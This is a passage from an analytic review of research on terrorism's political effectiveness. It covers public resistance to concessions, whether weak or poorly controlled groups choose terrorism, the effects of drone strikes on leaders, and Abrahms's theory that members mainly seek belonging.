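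Conceding reduced approval of the leader by 47 percentage points in Lebanon and 42 in the United States. Further attacks reduced it by only 16 and 11 points. The most telling comparison is between a leader who refused and faced a year of bombing and one who conceded and saw the attacks stop:

| Outcome | Approval in Lebanon | Approval in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leader refuses, attacks continue | 64% | 69% |
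| Leader concedes, attacks stop | 33% | 34% |

On these numbers, a leader who wanted to stay popular would do better to let the bombing continue. The demand was fairly modest, so a demand for territory might have met even more resistance. But the story mentioned possible links to al-Qaida, which may have made conceding look worse. A real campaign could also wear people down in ways that a short text cannot.

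The experiment does not show why people dislike concessions. Gottfried lists several possible reasons: the country loses something it values, the group may become stronger, other groups may copy it, and the group may never be satisfied. Only the last is Abrahms's mechanism, and the others could apply just as well to a group that attacked soldiers.

Advertising is an easier and more reliable aim, since violence nearly always gets attention, but that attention may not extend to the group's message. ProSocial World cites a 1980s study of how the *New York Times* and the *Times* of London covered 158 terrorist incidents. Less than 10 percent of the coverage in either paper dealt with the terrorists' grievances, even superficially. Attention may still bring money and recruits from existing sympathisers, which helps a group survive but doesn't bring the government any closer to conceding.

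A group that uses provocation wants the government to overreact, because indiscriminate retaliation turns more of the population against the state and towards the group. Abrahms's theory helps explain why this could work, since people who suffer the retaliation may infer that the government wants to destroy them. Wayne's findings on anger suggest that voters will often support such retaliation. But the group has to survive it before it can benefit from the new recruits, and gaining members does not necessarily bring the group closer to its goal if the enemy is also angrier.

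Groups use outbidding and intimidation to influence the people they claim to represent or want to control. A group outbids its rivals by using violence to show that it is more committed than they are and so deserves more support. Intimidation shows that the group can punish disobedience and that the government cannot prevent it. Both can protect a group from rivals and informers, but neither gives the government much reason to grant independence or leave office.

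Spoiling is the clearest exception to Fortna's argument. The attacker wants to wreck a peace settlement by persuading the other side that moderates are too weak or untrustworthy to keep it. The suspicion that Abrahms describes therefore helps the attacker. He cites polls from 1994 onwards showing that Palestinian terrorism made Israelis less likely to see Palestinians as partners for peace. If blocking a settlement is one of a group's stated aims, spoiling can bring political success. It does less for a group that also wants a state, since the wrecked settlement may have been the best chance of getting one.

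### Territory and signals of weakness

Terrorism also has a military limitation, because killing civilians in a distant city doesn't drive out the troops who hold a territory or keep them out. A separatist group that relies on terrorism therefore has to persuade the government to hand over the land, and Abrahms thinks the attacks prevent it from doing so. Guerrilla attacks, by contrast, can wear down the army. The Tamil Tigers held territory for years although Sri Lanka never agreed to give it up.

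The limitation matters less when a group wants something it does not have to hold by force, such as a change in foreign policy. But many groups want land or power. Of the 42 groups on the State Department's list in 2005, Kydd and Walter counted 31 that wanted to replace a government and 19 that wanted territory, with some wanting both.

Attacks on civilians may also be poor signals of strength. A signal is convincing only if a weaker group would find it hard to send, and attacking unprotected people usually takes less military strength than fighting an army. Suppose that half of all groups are strong, and that 20 percent of strong groups and 80 percent of weak ones attack civilians. If a government with no other information sees a group attack civilians, it should lower its estimate of the probability that the group is strong from 50 to 20 percent.

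The example assumes that weak groups use terrorism more often than strong ones. If the reverse were true, an attack would suggest that a group is strong. An attack may also show that a group is committed, even if it shows little strength, especially if the attackers are willing to die. A government may then believe that the group will keep fighting but still expect to defeat it.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

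Critics of terrorism often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns. They studied 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

This supports the view that violence is a poor way to pursue such aims, but it is weaker evidence about terrorism. The violent campaigns include guerrilla wars and rebellions in which armies fought each other, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of attacking civilians from the effect of taking up arms. Even the 26 percent rate is well above the rates in most counts of terrorist groups. That could mean terrorism is less effective than other violence, or that campaigns large enough to enter the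 data already had better prospects than most terrorist groups.

Gottfried points out that selection is also a problem. A movement that can draw large crowds to protests has less need for violence, and its popularity may help it win with or without violence. If a government shoots demonstrators, the movement opposing it may turn to violence and then lose because the government is so ruthless.

### Whether the mechanism depends on weakness

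Abrahms's mechanism may partly reflect the weakness of the attackers. To coerce a government, a group must credibly threaten to continue its attacks and credibly promise to stop them. A weak group may be unable to do either, because the government can wait for the police to defeat it and the group's leaders may be unable to make every member respect a ceasefire. A public that refuses to negotiate with such a group may be judging its weakness correctly rather than misreading its aims.

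The hostage experiment provides evidence against part of this objection. Participants trusted the group's promise less when the hostages died, even though the group, its demand and its promise were the same in both versions, so weakness alone cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured beliefs about an imaginary group. If a real group had almost no chance of winning concessions to begin with, the killings could destroy its credibility without changing the outcome.

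Abrahms also doubts that weakness leads groups to attack civilians. He argues that groups usually start with military targets and turn to civilians as they grow stronger. His examples are the Chechens between their two wars, al-Qaida between 1998 and 2001, and the Palestinians during the first intifada. Three examples are too few to establish a general pattern, and a group can become better organised while remaining far weaker than the state it is fighting.

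In ProSocial World he makes a stronger claim, that terrorism lowers the odds of concessions even after accounting for the attackers' relative weakness. Testing that claim requires comparing groups of equal strength. If harm to civilians drives people to resist, states that bomb cities should also meet resistance, even though they have far more power to carry out their threats.

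## The view that terrorism is chosen by weak and poorly controlled groups

If attacks on civilians make governments less willing to give in, it is strange that groups keep carrying them out. One explanation is that groups that would have failed anyway are more likely to choose terrorism.

Researchers variously take this view to mean that groups that use terrorism are small and weak compared with the state they oppose, that their members lack skill, or that their leaders cannot control what members do. These claims need separate evidence, because a large rebel army can have undisciplined soldiers and a cell of twelve people can be skilled and obedient. Any of these traits can explain terrorist groups' poor political record only if it makes a group both more likely to use terrorism and less likely to succeed.

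### Weakness against the state

The political scientist Martha Crenshaw made an early version of the weapon-of-the-weak argument in *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981). She argued that a small group that cannot win wide support, or will not wait for it, may choose terrorism because it is cheap and needs few people. In James DeNardo's formal model of protest, from *Power in Numbers* (1985), a movement puts pressure on a government through the number of people it mobilises and the violence it uses. Violence adds pressure but drives moderate supporters away. Losing them does serious harm to a mass movement, but a small radical group has few moderates to lose and few other ways to apply pressure.

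Some militants use the same argument to justify terrorism. Sayeed Siyam of Hamas said that the group used its own methods because it had no Apache helicopters. As Fortna points out in *Is Terrorism a "Weapon of the Weak"?*, almost no rebel group has them, yet most do not use terrorism. The Tamil Tigers, the only rebels in recent decades with air and naval forces, were notorious for terrorism.

Fortna (2023), in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, tested the claim on rebel groups in civil wars. She counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks, such as the bombing of a bus or a market. The definition used here is broader and includes assassinations of civilians and violence meant to stop people from helping the enemy. Her narrower definition should favour the claim, since indiscriminate attacks take less ability than assassinations or attacks on soldiers. If weak groups are no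 more likely than strong ones to use the easiest kind of terrorism, they are unlikely to favour the harder kinds.

Fortna examined all rebel groups from 1970 to 2013, using several measures of strength and counting both attacks and deaths. No kind of weakness had a consistent and statistically significant link with terrorism.

| Kind of weakness | What Fortna found |
|---|---|
| Low overall strength compared with the government | The very few groups as strong as the government, or stronger, seem less likely to use terrorism. Very weak groups are no more likely to use it than weak ones. |
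| Low popular support in ethnic conflicts | Groups with less support kill more people, but are no more likely to use terrorism and do not carry out more attacks. |
| Low fighting or mobilisation capacity, or no territory | No consistent link |
| No rough terrain to fight from | These groups may be less likely to use terrorism. |
| Being close to defeat | These groups may be less likely to use terrorism. |

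Even among the strongest groups there are exceptions, such as the Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab in Somalia.

The data from Fortna's 2015 study, *Do Terrorists Win?*, are less clear. Among 70 groups, stronger ones were less likely to use terrorism, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). If strength made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But 70 groups are too few to rule out a real link. At the 95 percent level, the result is compatible with a link almost three times as strong as the one in the data, or with one about three-quarters as strong in the opposite direction.

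Asal, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Carrots, sticks, and insurgent targeting of civilians*, followed 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012 and recorded whether each group attacked civilians in a given year. The groups did so in about 40 percent of the yearly records. A group's size had no significant effect, and groups that held territory were much more likely to use terrorism.

Asal and colleagues also found that a group was more likely to attack civilians the year after a government used force against it or arrested its members, but only if the group had at least 1,000 members. If terrorism were a last resort for the weak, repression should have had its greatest effect on small groups. They suggest that small groups cannot absorb the repression and still strike back.

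These results are not conclusive about group size. The researchers put groups of unknown size in the lowest size category, which could blur a real difference between small and large groups. They also controlled for each group's past terrorism, which could hide an effect of size that had been there from the start. A group counted as using terrorism in a given year if it attacked civilians even once, so large groups may have qualified more often because they carried out more attacks of every kind. Terrorism was also more common in richer countries, whose governments tend to be stronger. This fits the claim that terrorism is a weapon of the weak, but Asal and colleagues warn against reading much into such a rough measure.

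Some researchers think groups turn to terrorism when they are losing. Polo and González tested this in *The Power to Resist* with monthly data on rebels in Africa, Asia and the Middle East from 1989 to 2009. Of the 159 groups that suffered military losses, 84 (53 percent) never used terrorism.

Losses led to terrorism mainly where the rebels could expect it to win them support. A government with a history of indiscriminate repression might respond to terrorism with more repression and drive people towards the rebels. Rebels who drew their support from one ethnic or religious group could attack outsiders without losing that support. After heavy losses, rebels with this kind of base were 110 percent more likely to use terrorism the next month than rebels without it. When there had been no losses, the difference was not significant.

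Battlefield defeats can therefore lead to terrorism, but only in some groups. This is compatible with Fortna's finding about groups close to defeat, because a group can lose badly in one month without being about to lose the war.

These tests do not settle whether weaker groups direct a larger share of their attacks at civilians. Suppose a strong group carries out 200 attacks in a year and a weak one carries out 25, and each attacks civilians 20 times. Both commit the same amount of terrorism, but it makes up 10 percent of the strong group's attacks and 80 percent of the weak group's. Abrahms sorted the 28 groups in his comparison by their main target, so those that mostly attacked civilians could be weaker than the others even if strength does not predict how many attacks on civilians a group carries out.

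### Groups too small to fight a war

If strong and weak rebels are equally likely to use terrorism, differences in strength cannot explain why rebels who use it do worse than rebels who don't. In the earlier worked example, if half of the strong campaigns and half of the weak ones had chosen terrorism, campaigns that used it and campaigns that didn't would both have succeeded 17 percent of the time.

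But these findings come from civil war data, which leave out the smallest groups. About 70 percent of the groups that Asal and colleagues studied had at least 1,000 members. Lists of terrorist groups include many much smaller organisations, many of which never killed anyone.

A hypothetical population might contain 100 rebel armies, half of which use terrorism regardless of their strength, and 400 tiny groups that all use it. A researcher who studied only the rebel armies would find no link between weakness and terrorism. Yet 400 of the 450 groups that used terrorism would be tiny, and few of them would have much chance of winning by any method.

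Weakness may therefore explain much of the low success rate in Jones and Libicki's list of 648 groups, even if it explains little about civil wars. Researchers cannot easily say how much, because nobody has a matching list of small groups that stayed peaceful. Without one, they cannot tell whether small groups are especially likely to choose terrorism or whether only the violent ones attract enough attention to be listed.

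### The skill of recruits

The evidence on recruits mostly contradicts the common belief that terrorists are poor and uneducated. That belief might suggest that groups fail because they attract incapable members. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with other Lebanese of similar ages. Of the fighters, 28 percent had been poor, compared with 33 percent of the others, and 47 percent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 percent. Many Hezbollah fighters attacked soldiers, so this is partly evidence about guerrillas. But the economist Claude Berrebi found a larger gap in education among Palestinian suicide bombers. More than half had studied beyond high school, compared with less than 15 percent of the Palestinian population.

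Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's model in *The Quality of Terror* (2005) explains how this can happen even if most volunteers have little education:

1. People with poor job prospects give up less by joining a group, so they are more likely to volunteer than equally committed people with good prospects.
2. The group has more volunteers than it needs and prefers capable ones.
3. It screens the volunteers and takes the best of them.

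Suppose 100 people volunteer, 20 of them well educated, and the group needs 15. If the group uses education as a sign of ability, all 15 recruits will be well educated even though 80 percent of the volunteers are not. In the model, a recession could also increase terrorism without making the typical terrorist poor, because a larger number of capable people volunteer when jobs disappear and the group can choose from among them.

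A group can screen recruits only if it has volunteers to turn away. Hezbollah and Hamas were popular enough to be selective, but an obscure group with six members may have to take anyone who asks to join. The education of Hezbollah's fighters is therefore weak evidence about the tiny groups that fill the long lists of terrorist groups, and many of those could still lack skilled members.

The view that weak and poorly controlled groups choose terrorism does not explain the best-known failures well, since groups such as al-Qaida were good at killing. Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found in a 2007 study that Palestinian groups gave older and better-educated bombers more important targets, and that these bombers killed more people.

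### The trade-off between secrecy and control

Skilled members can still damage a group if they and its leaders want different things. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro studies this problem in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders depend on operatives whose actions they cannot fully observe, which economists call a principal-agent problem. The usual remedies are to give instructions, check the work and punish disobedience, but in a terrorist group every message or meeting gives the security services another chance to find the group.

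For example, suppose a leader can prevent an attack by contacting the members who are planning it. The group would lose 10 units of political support from the attack and 100 from the leader's capture. The leader should make contact only if doing so raises the risk of capture by less than 10 percentage points. If better surveillance increases the added risk from 5 points to 15, the leader will stay silent and the attack will go ahead, even though the leader thinks it is a mistake.

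*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) describes similar behaviour in Pakistan's tribal areas. To avoid American drones, militant leaders there gave up communication devices, stopped attending meetings and went months without contacting their operatives.

Less control means more violence only if operatives want more of it than their leaders do. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, Abrahms gives several reasons why they might. Junior members may commit atrocities to gain promotion. They have less access to the group's resources, so they choose easier targets. They also have less experience of the political damage that attacks on civilians can do. Rigterink adds that groups may select operatives for their willingness to use violence and leaders for other qualities.

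She cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, in which leaders were less inclined to violence than followers. Al-Qaida in Iraq is a well-known example of a branch that went further than its superiors wanted. It ignored orders to stop beheadings and other tactics that eventually lost it public support.

### Groups with weak leadership

Abrahms and Potter, in *Explaining Terrorism*, argue that groups are more likely to attack civilians when their leaders have little control. They compared militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa and found that those without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. Stam and Potter (2013), in *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, put the number of groups at over a hundred and reported that attacks on civilians were equally common where leaders had trouble getting instructions to ordinary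 members. Abrahms reports that operatives became more inclined to attack civilians as they moved further from their leaders.

Abrahms and Potter conclude, for example, that the Palestinian al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade turned to terrorism during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, because pressure on its leaders left junior members free to act as they already wanted to.

A government crackdown can complicate both the comparison and the case study because it can simultaneously break up a group's leadership, anger its members and reduce its chances of winning. Groups with weak leaders might then attack civilians more often for reasons other than a lack of control.

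Other datasets support this view only partly. Polo and González compared rebels with strong central leadership to internally divided ones. In one of their main models, centralised groups had almost 40 percent lower odds of using terrorism in a given month. The estimated effect of central leadership was negative in all ten main models but statistically significant in only three. It was not significant in any of the four that counted only attacks on private citizens, where we would expect a clear effect if the theory were right.

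Asal and colleagues found no significant link between terrorism and the type of leadership. But they classified leadership by whether a group had a governing council, a single leader without deputies or some other arrangement. A council may have excellent control over its members and a single leader may have very little, so this is a weak test of the theory.

### What happens after a leader is killed

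Drone strikes provide a better test because luck often decides whether a strike aimed at a leader kills him. Abrahms and Potter found that groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes weakened their leadership. Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership matters*, compared successful strikes with failed ones and found a similar shift towards civilian targets. But they had to treat all the militant groups in the region as one. If strikes became more accurate while violence was rising for other reasons, they could have wrongly attributed the rise to the successful strikes. Rigterink found that the chance of a hit did change greatly over time.

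She avoided this problem by recording each targeted leader's group. She then compared the change in a group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss, accounting for lasting differences between groups and general changes over time. Before the strikes, attacks had followed similar trends in both sets of cases. Her definition of terrorism is broader than the one used here because it can include attacks on military targets.

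Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, and in those months it ranged from 47.7 to 70.3 percent.

Attacks might also have increased because members wanted revenge or because the group wanted to show that it had survived, so Rigterink checked several other predictions of the control theory. Attacks on civilian and private targets were among those that increased most, as were attacks that the group did not publicly claim. The effect was stronger in groups that relied more on central control, and hits were also followed by infighting and signs that groups were splitting. These findings fit a loss of control, but attacks on military targets and attacks that groups claimed increased too, so a wish to show strength may also have played a part.

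Some studies of other campaigns against terrorist leaders find that killing leaders reduces attacks or speeds up a group's decline, while others find no effect or an increase in violence. Research on drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas generally finds that they reduced violence there. Rigterink counted each group's attacks anywhere in the world, which may explain part of the difference.

Her results also suggest a limit to how much terrorism poor control can explain. If a leader's death increases attacks by 47.7 to 70.3 percent, the death accounts for between 32 and 41 percent of the attacks in those months. The rest would have happened even if the drone had missed. Some of those attacks may have gone against the surviving leader's wishes, but these groups also regularly used violence under their old leaders.

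### Whether poor control also causes failure

Even if poor control leads to terrorism, the tactic itself may still cause the group to fail. Members might attack civilians against their leaders' wishes, and the attacks might turn the public against concessions. A leader who regained control could then improve the group's prospects by stopping the attacks. This damage is part of U₁ − U₀, the effect of the tactic in the earlier equation.

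Poor control could also ruin a group's chances even if its members attacked only soldiers, because its leaders could not enforce a ceasefire. In that case, control is a confounder and adds to the selection effect, U₀ − N₀. Such a group would gain little from sparing civilians unless its leaders also gained control of its members.

The Pakistani Taliban show how hard it is to separate the effects of terrorism from those of poor control. Their members probably carried out attacks after the group had signed a peace agreement with the Pakistani government, and their leader denied involvement. Such attacks can both anger the public and show that the leader's promises are unreliable. Comparing broken ceasefires could help separate these effects. Attacks on civilians during a ceasefire should damage negotiations much more than attacks on soldiers if the main problem is terrorism, but about as much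 if it is poor control.

The public can also distrust a group whose leaders have some control over its violence. Asal and colleagues note that FARC, a Colombian rebel group that attacked many civilians, sometimes reduced its violence when the government offered concessions. Its leaders therefore seem to have had some control. Yet Colombian voters rejected a peace deal with FARC in a 2016 referendum, partly because they doubted that it would keep its promises and thought it had escaped punishment for its terrorism. This favours the view that terrorism itself harms the groups that use it, though the setback was temporary.

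Northern Ireland shows that a government can sometimes make peace even when militants break away. When the Provisional IRA began negotiating with Britain, opponents of the talks within the movement formed the Real IRA and used terrorism to try to stop the peace process. The Provisional IRA did not increase its own violence, and the peace agreement survived. Leaders may not need to control every militant who shares their cause if the government can tell their group apart from the breakaway group.

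Asal and colleagues studied 140 groups and found that terrorism was less likely in the year after a government offered talks or concessions. This suggests that many leaders can restrain their members when they have a reason to. But the finding was not significant in some of their tests, and governments offered concessions without also using force in only about 4 percent of the yearly records. Governments may also have preferred to negotiate with groups that were already well disciplined.

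The studies of leadership measure whom groups attack and how often, but not whether those groups achieve their political aims. The evidence that poor control causes terrorism is therefore reasonably good, while the argument about bargaining, which links poor control to political failure, is plausible but largely untested.

Poor control also cannot explain terrorism that a group's leaders chose themselves. The Tamil Tigers had a highly centralised command and used terrorism for decades before the Sri Lankan army defeated them in 2009. Osama bin Laden approved the September 11 attacks, al-Qaida's most damaging. These leaders either expected terrorism to bring them closer to their aims or had other reasons for using it, such as keeping the group together.

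## The view that terrorists mainly want to belong

Leaders may order attacks to hold their group together, even when the attacks do nothing for its stated aims. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) generalizes this idea, arguing that people take part in terrorism mainly for close ties with fellow members and care less about political results. If he is right, a group can fail to achieve its stated aims and still give its members most of what they wanted.

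### The strategic model

Abrahms sets his account against the strategic model, the view that people use terrorism because they expect it to achieve political aims better than the alternatives. He considers this the dominant view among researchers and governments, and lists his own 2006 article on terrorism's failures among its applications. In the strategic model, a person turns to terrorism when its expected political gains, minus its costs, exceed those of other forms of protest. This requires three assumptions:

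1. Terrorists have fairly stable and consistent political goals, which match their group's platform.
2. They weigh the likely political results of at least the most obvious options.
3. They choose terrorism because they expect it to produce better political results than those other options.

The assumptions don't require people to consider every option or predict perfectly. But if they hold, people with stable goals should not fight others who share them. People who weigh their options should try promising peaceful methods first, and people who care about political results should stop using terrorism if it keeps failing.

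### Seven puzzles

Abrahms lists seven common habits of terrorist groups that he thinks the strategic model cannot explain:

1. **Terrorism rarely wins concessions.** After the IRA attacked the British public, polls showed that British people became less willing to withdraw from Northern Ireland.
2. **Groups do not save terrorism for a last resort.** Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian groups of the 1960s and early 1970s. They found terrorism from the very start of the wave of protest, when legal ways to protest were still open.
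3. **Groups reject compromise.** The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades say they want a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. In January 2001, when Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, offered Gaza and most of the West Bank, they responded with a wave of terrorism.
4. **Political platforms keep changing.** The PKK, a Kurdish group in Turkey, has moved between jihad, Marxist revolution and a Kurdish homeland that would be neither Islamist nor Marxist.
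5. **Most attacks are anonymous.** Unknown attackers carried out 64 percent of terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and the time Abrahms wrote. In Iraq, the US military struggled to tell whether Sunni or Shia groups were responsible, although their demands were very different.
6. **Groups with the same aim fight each other.** In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers concentrated on destroying other Tamil organisations that also wanted a Tamil state.
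7. **Groups carry on when their cause has failed or disappeared.** The end of the Vietnam War left the Red Army Faction, a Marxist group in West Germany, without a revolutionary cause. It took up the Palestinian one.

A defender of the strategic model might say that some groups refuse to compromise because their aims are too extreme for any government to accept. Abrahms replies that achieving part of an aim is better than achieving nothing. Hamas claims all of historic Palestine, but it also values the West Bank and Gaza, so he would expect it to accept those territories in exchange for peace if it cared only about its platform. But even then, Hamas might refuse if it expected to gain more by holding out.

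Terrorists might also overestimate their chances. Abrahms doubts that such a mistake could last for decades. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that a few years of war should teach each side how strong and determined the other is.

Some of the habits are better established than others. Abrahms says few groups give up violence for ordinary politics, but in Jones and Libicki's count, turning to politics or peaceful activism was the most common way groups gave up terrorism. Some habits could also serve a political purpose. The Tamil Tigers, for instance, became the dominant Tamil group by destroying their rivals.

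### How a failing group can satisfy its members

Abrahms explains the seven habits using the natural systems model from the study of organisations. Earlier theorists such as Max Weber and Frederick Taylor had treated an organisation as a means of achieving its official goals, and assumed that members joined to achieve them. Chester Barnard, an American business executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that most people instead decide whether to take part based on what they will personally gain, which may have little to do with the official goals. He thought the most important benefit was a sense of solidarity, which he called the "condition of communion".

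The natural systems model predicts that organisations whose members mostly value solidarity will try to survive even when this damages their official goals. An amateur football team, for example, can lose every match and still keep its players if they enjoy each other's company. They might even refuse to merge with a better team if that meant splitting up.

Suppose every member of a movement values its political aim at 100 units. A terrorist group has a 5 percent chance of achieving the aim and a peaceful party has a 20 percent chance, so their expected political values are 5 and 20 units. Someone who cares only about politics should join the party. But someone who also values the company of the terrorist group's members at 30 units, and would find no such company in the party, should join the terrorist group, because it is worth 35 units to them and the party is worth 20.

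Suppose the government offers a settlement that meets a quarter of the aim but requires the armed group to disband. The settlement is worth 25 units. A member who cares only about politics should accept it, because fighting on is worth only 5 to them. A member who also values the group's company should refuse, because fighting on is worth 35 to them. Both want the same political outcome and choose rationally, but only the first acts as the strategic model predicts.

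Abrahms explains the other habits similarly. A group that keeps changing its demands can never run out of reasons to exist. Anonymous attacks make reprisals less likely, though they leave the government with nobody to negotiate with. Killing members of a rival group removes a competitor for recruits. Even failing to win concessions helps a group survive, because it still has something to fight for.

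The theory does not require terrorists to be irrational. Abrahms cites the terrorism scholar Louise Richardson, who reports that psychiatric studies almost unanimously find terrorists to be psychologically normal. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the theory in a magazine column, *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* (2008), where he writes that the groups "have a different goal" rather than being ineffective. He compares their members to young people who join street gangs to be part of a community.

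Abrahms infers members' goals from what their groups give up, much as economists infer what people value from what they buy. If a group repeatedly sacrifices its political aims to stay together, he concludes that its members care more about staying together than about those aims. He contrasts such groups with conventional armies, which also encourage close ties between soldiers but do so to help them win battles.

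A group must survive to achieve anything, so people who cared only about politics might also protect their organisation, at least for a while, in the hope of winning later. The group's behaviour alone therefore cannot establish why its members belong to it. The view that they mainly want to belong also needs evidence about the members themselves.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers had noticed the importance of belonging well before 2008. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes several of them from a 2004 review by the psychologist Randy Borum. In 1984 the psychiatrist Jerrold Post described people on the margins of society who found in a terrorist group a family and their first real sense of belonging. Martha Crenshaw wrote in 1988 that recruits are often attracted at first to the group itself, not to an abstract ideology or to violence. Della Porta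 found in 1992 that Italian militants usually went underground with a clique of friends rather than alone, and that some joined out of solidarity with a friend who had been arrested or had gone into hiding.

Post's claim describes an emotional need, while della Porta's describes how people came to join. Someone can follow a friend into a group without having been lonely beforehand. Borum treated belonging as one of three common motives, alongside a sense of injustice and a search for identity.

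Abrahms went further by making belonging the main motive and using it to explain how whole organisations behave. According to him, earlier scholars who applied organisation theory to terrorism had always used it to supplement the strategic model rather than to challenge it.

### Evidence about members

Abrahms's article cites interviews with 1,100 Turkish terrorists, who were ten times more likely to say they had joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. The sample is large, but Abrahms took the result from a 2007 conference presentation by the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid and does not describe how the interviewers worded the question. Prisoners might also play down their beliefs, since following a friend sounds less threatening than wanting to overthrow the state.

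A smaller Turkish study had different results. Teymur (2007), in *A Conceptual Map for Understanding the Terrorist Recruitment Process*, analysed records on 144 members of Turkish Hezbollah, a mainly Kurdish Sunni group with no known link to the Lebanese Hezbollah. Of the 139 members with a recorded first contact, 72 percent had met the group through a friend or relative. But the most important reason members gave for joining was political closeness to the group in about 50 percent of cases, injustice in only 9 percent and family problems in 5 percent.

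These two results are compatible, because one concerns how people found the group and the other why they joined it. A person may hear about a job from a friend and take it for the money. Teymur's figures on motives may exaggerate the role of politics, since they come from reports members wrote for their own organisation, and members had good reason to sound committed. Even so, more than 90 percent of the members came from families that supported right-wing or radical right-wing parties, which suggests that the group recruited mainly among people who already sympathised with its politics.

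Abrahms also cites a study of 516 detainees at the American prison at Guantanamo Bay. He writes that knowing a member of al-Qaida predicted turning to terrorism significantly better than believing in jihad did. The study, *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries* (Felter and Brachman, 2007), supports this only in part. Felter and Brachman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, coded the unclassified evidence that the government had prepared for hearings on whether to keep holding the men. They found a personal connection to a member of al-Qaida, the Taliban or a similar group in 62 percent of the files, and a stated commitment to violent jihad in 19 percent.

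Felter and Brachman then examined which kinds of evidence tended to appear together, holding the other evidence in each file constant:

| Role recorded in the file | Increase in likelihood with a personal connection | Increase in likelihood with a commitment to jihad |
|---|---|---|
| Support role, such as cook or driver | 19 points | 12 points |
| Fighter | 10 points | 17 points |
| Took part in or supported hostilities | No significant change | No significant change |

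Connections were therefore the better predictor of support roles, and commitment of fighting. Neither result shows what leads people to terrorism, because the US government had detained everyone in the sample as an enemy combatant. Testing that would require a comparison with similar men who had never joined a militant group. Connections may also appear more often because they are easier to record than beliefs, and many detainees could have formed them after joining. The most common connection was to a Taliban member, which is to be expected of someone who fought for the Taliban.

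The psychiatrist Marc Sageman collected the biographies of 172 jihadists from al-Qaida and its allies for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Abrahms reports that 80 percent were cultural outsiders, living in non-Muslim countries as unassimilated immigrants or the children of immigrants. According to Borum's review, nearly two-thirds of the sample joined with a group of friends or had a longtime friend who was already a member.

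This is better evidence for the role of friends than for the role of loneliness. Someone who joins with a group of friends already has companions, and many of Sageman's jihadists were married. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes a 2003 review by the anthropologist Scott Atran, which similarly reported that suicide attackers were generally not friendless, fatherless or jobless. Friendship could still matter to people like these if they wanted to keep the friends they had.

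Abrahms also argues that many members know little about their group's cause. In interviews with IRA members, the sociologist Robert White found that nearly half had been unaware of discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland, although the IRA's statements often mentioned it. Discrimination is therefore unlikely to have motivated those members, but they could still have shared the IRA's main aim of ending British rule in Northern Ireland.

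Some leaders were also vague. When asked what kind of society they wanted, the leader of Peru's Shining Path said the group had not studied the question enough, and a leader of the Japanese Red Army said they did not know what it would be like. These answers suggest that the leaders had no detailed plan for government. They are weaker evidence that the leaders cared little about politics, since people can be determined to destroy a system without knowing what should replace it.

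Abrahms also cites a 2006 study by Cronin, which identified seven reasons for the decline of terrorist groups, the most common being a failure to attract a new generation. Abrahms takes this to mean that young people join for companionship and lose interest when the members are much older. But a cause can also lose its appeal between generations, as revolutionary Marxism did in much of Europe.

His clearest example of a successful policy against terrorism is Italy's treatment of the Red Brigades, a Marxist group, in the early 1980s. The government shortened prison sentences for members who informed on their comrades, which bred mistrust and soon led to the group's collapse. The belonging account would predict this. However, the informers also told the police whom to arrest, which would have damaged the group whatever its members wanted.

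Abrahms acknowledges that the field has few representative samples or controlled studies, and he does not claim that one motive explains every terrorist. The evidence he collected gives fairly good support to the narrower conclusion that friends and relatives often determine who joins a terrorist group. It is much less clear that most members value those relationships more than the group's political aims.

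### A bolder version

Gwern Branwen's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* takes the belonging account further. Abrahms says solidarity is the main motive for most terrorists, which leaves room for politics as a secondary one. Gwern writes that terrorism is "not even about politics" but about socialising. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Gwern presents terrorism as one of several activities whose stated purpose is not the real one.

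Gwern adds status as a motive, arguing that if anger about American policy drove people to al-Qaida, they should have joined before September 2001 to help it strike. But recruitment rose afterwards, when al-Qaida was famous and membership had become more dangerous. That fits both a desire for prestige and the strategic model. People who shared al-Qaida's aims may have joined because the attacks convinced them that it could achieve something, and the American response gave them new grievances.

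The essay applies the theory to people who have never met their fellow militants. It compares users of online jihadist forums to players of online games, who often keep playing for their team rather than to win. It also argues that many supposed lone attackers had social ties to other extremists. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had lived with people who shared his views and had help from an accomplice. Gwern regards true loners such as Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs by post for 17 years, as very rare exceptions.

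This makes the theory broader but harder to test. Almost everyone has some contact with like-minded people, particularly online, so finding such contact in an attacker's past does not show that it was the motive. The comparison with games is more useful because it yields a prediction. People who get companionship from a forum should have little reason to leave it and commit violence, so Gwern expects most of them to be harmless.

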